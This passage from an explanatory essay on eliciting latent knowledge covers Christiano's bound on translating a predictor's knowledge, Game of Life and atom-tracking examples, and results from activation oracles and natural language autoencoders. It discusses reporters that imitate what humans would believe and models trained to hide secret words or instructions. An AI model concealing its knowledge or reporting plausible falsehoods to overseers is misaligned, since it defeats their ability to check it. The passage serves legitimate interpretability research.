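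This would reconcile two things Christiano says about translation. He says it can become arbitrarily complex because predictors can, but he doesn't think it can become arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. Training a predictor and a reporter together might then not take many more resources than training the predictor alone.

The 401 clues fit the bound because the predictor has to combine them to forecast well, and a reporter can read the total at that step. The bound is harder to defend when the predictor uses the details that make up a fact without ever combining them.

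### Large objects in the Game of Life

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a world that consists entirely of John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor knows these rules. It considers many possible histories of the grid, discards those that don't fit its observations, and forecasts from the rest. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally and one that flickers. If someone asks whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator needs a definition of that object as a pattern of cells, and has to look for the pattern in the predictor's histories.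 The human simulator needs only a model of how such objects usually behave.

As the objects get larger, the translator's description of each one and the time it takes to check for a match both grow in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that the human simulator's length and running time grow more slowly. If so, for large enough objects, a training method that favoured short or fast reporters would favour the human simulator.

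They wrote the example to compare the two reporters, but it also bears on Christiano's bound. Suppose an object has a million cells and its pattern has no shorter description. The predictor updates all those cells at every step of every history it considers, so checking them once, at one place, takes no longer than a step of prediction. The bound therefore seems to hold for running time.

The translator is far longer than the rules of the game and people's description of the object combined. The rules fit into a table of 18 entries, because a cell is either alive or dead and has between 0 and 8 live neighbours. The description might take a few hundred bits, but the translator needs about a million bits for the pattern.

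The translator could avoid storing the pattern by searching for one that behaves as people describe, but it might have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns. As with the key, this moves the million bits from the program's length to the logarithm of its running time. A better way is to run the rules from random starting grids and look for objects that behave as described. That could work quickly for objects that often form by themselves, which are probably the ones people have names for. It wouldn't help with rare or carefully designed objects.

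A long translator is also hard to train, because each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information. With labels alone, we would need at least a million to pick the right pattern out of 2^1,000,000 candidates.

### A predictor that tracks only atoms

Christiano and colleagues describe a less artificial version, in which a predictor models the world in terms of low-level physics and the reporter has to state how many people are in a room. Such a predictor might track every atom without ever grouping atoms into objects, even though grouping them would save computation, and so have no concept of a diamond.

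By the loss-based definition, a predictor that tracks atoms could still know that the diamond is on the pedestal. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, and if we replaced all their recorded positions with those from a night when the diamond was gone, the forecast footage would show an empty pedestal. The reporter, the program that translates atom positions into a statement about the diamond, can also be short. Diamond is a crystal that repeats a unit of eight atoms, so the reporter could check for that arrangement at a sample of points above the pedestal. Recognising a person from atoms would take a far longer program, although the predictor tracks the person's atoms in the same way.

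How diffuse a fact is therefore depends on both the question and the predictor. The length of the translation comes from the gap between people's concepts and the predictor's, and the bound has no term for that gap. Adding the gap to the term for people's concepts would make that term depend on the predictor too, and the bound would be much less useful.

Christiano and colleagues think a predictor that represents the world as atoms is a useful mental picture but unlikely in practice. They worry much more about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither more detailed nor more abstract than people's, and may not match any concept a person would recognise. Their evidence is that language models contain some structures researchers can recognise and many they can't. The arithmetic experiments made some of that mess intelligible, but Nikankin and colleagues already knew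 the answers to the sums, so they could tell when a probe had found the right thing.

### Models that describe other models' internal states

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to describe in words another model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. These describers are close to general-purpose reporters. Most of the models they describe are assistants rather than pure predictors, but the results give some idea of how much of an internal state a reporter can express.

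Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions and exercises in guessing the words before or after a passage. They then tested these oracles on models separately trained to hide something or to learn new facts.

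| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Best earlier method that looks inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% |
| A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% |
| Facts about invented people (open models) | About 14% | About 5% (an untrained model reading the activations) |
| Facts about invented people (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 35% | Below 35% (an untrained model reading the activations) |

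Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and usually give an answer even when they have little information. The models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may never have stored the facts very firmly. The oracles' low scores for these people therefore don't show that the facts were too spread out to report.

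Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and ELK is hardest where nobody knows the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain activations without known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so nobody has to say what the activation means. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

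The descriptions also contained many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors in the four describers Anthropic had released. One judge, a language model, saw only the description and had to classify the original text, for example by topic or tense. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the original text.

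| Model described | Texts classified correctly from the description | Claims that the text contradicted or didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even when most of it is wrong. In one case, the text gave the real name behind a singer's stage name. The description conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but included several invented names. An owner who asked such a reporter about the vault might learn that something was wrong with the camera but get a false account of the problem.

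These figures may overstate the errors about the activations. A model can represent something that the text doesn't state, such as a guess about its author, and the judge would count a correct report of that guess as unsupported. This is unlikely to explain the invented names, though.

Part of the trouble comes from what the training rewards. When Lek and colleagues repeated it on three models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the rebuilt activations improved. They also show that a description can contain real information and earn no reward for it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be an arrow of length 1 pointing up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is one bit of information. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best single guess is still zero, its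 average error is unchanged, and the description earns no reward. Their own method rewards such information by having the second model use the description to remove noise from the activation. It kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, so the activations contained information that a linear probe could extract but the descriptions left out.

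A correct description also doesn't prove that the describer read the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, the describer could have worked out everything in its descriptions from the model's input text. A SmartVault reporter that worked this way would be close to a human simulator, because it would infer its answers from the footage.

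Changing the activation is a better check, as it was in the replacement procedure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's internal state at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. About half the time, the next line ended with the new rhyme or something like it. They suggest that the other attempts may have failed because the plan matters more at a different layer, the rebuilt activations were inaccurate, or the plan was spread across several words. Only the last explanation would make the knowledge itself hard to report, and the experiment doesn't distinguish it from the other two.
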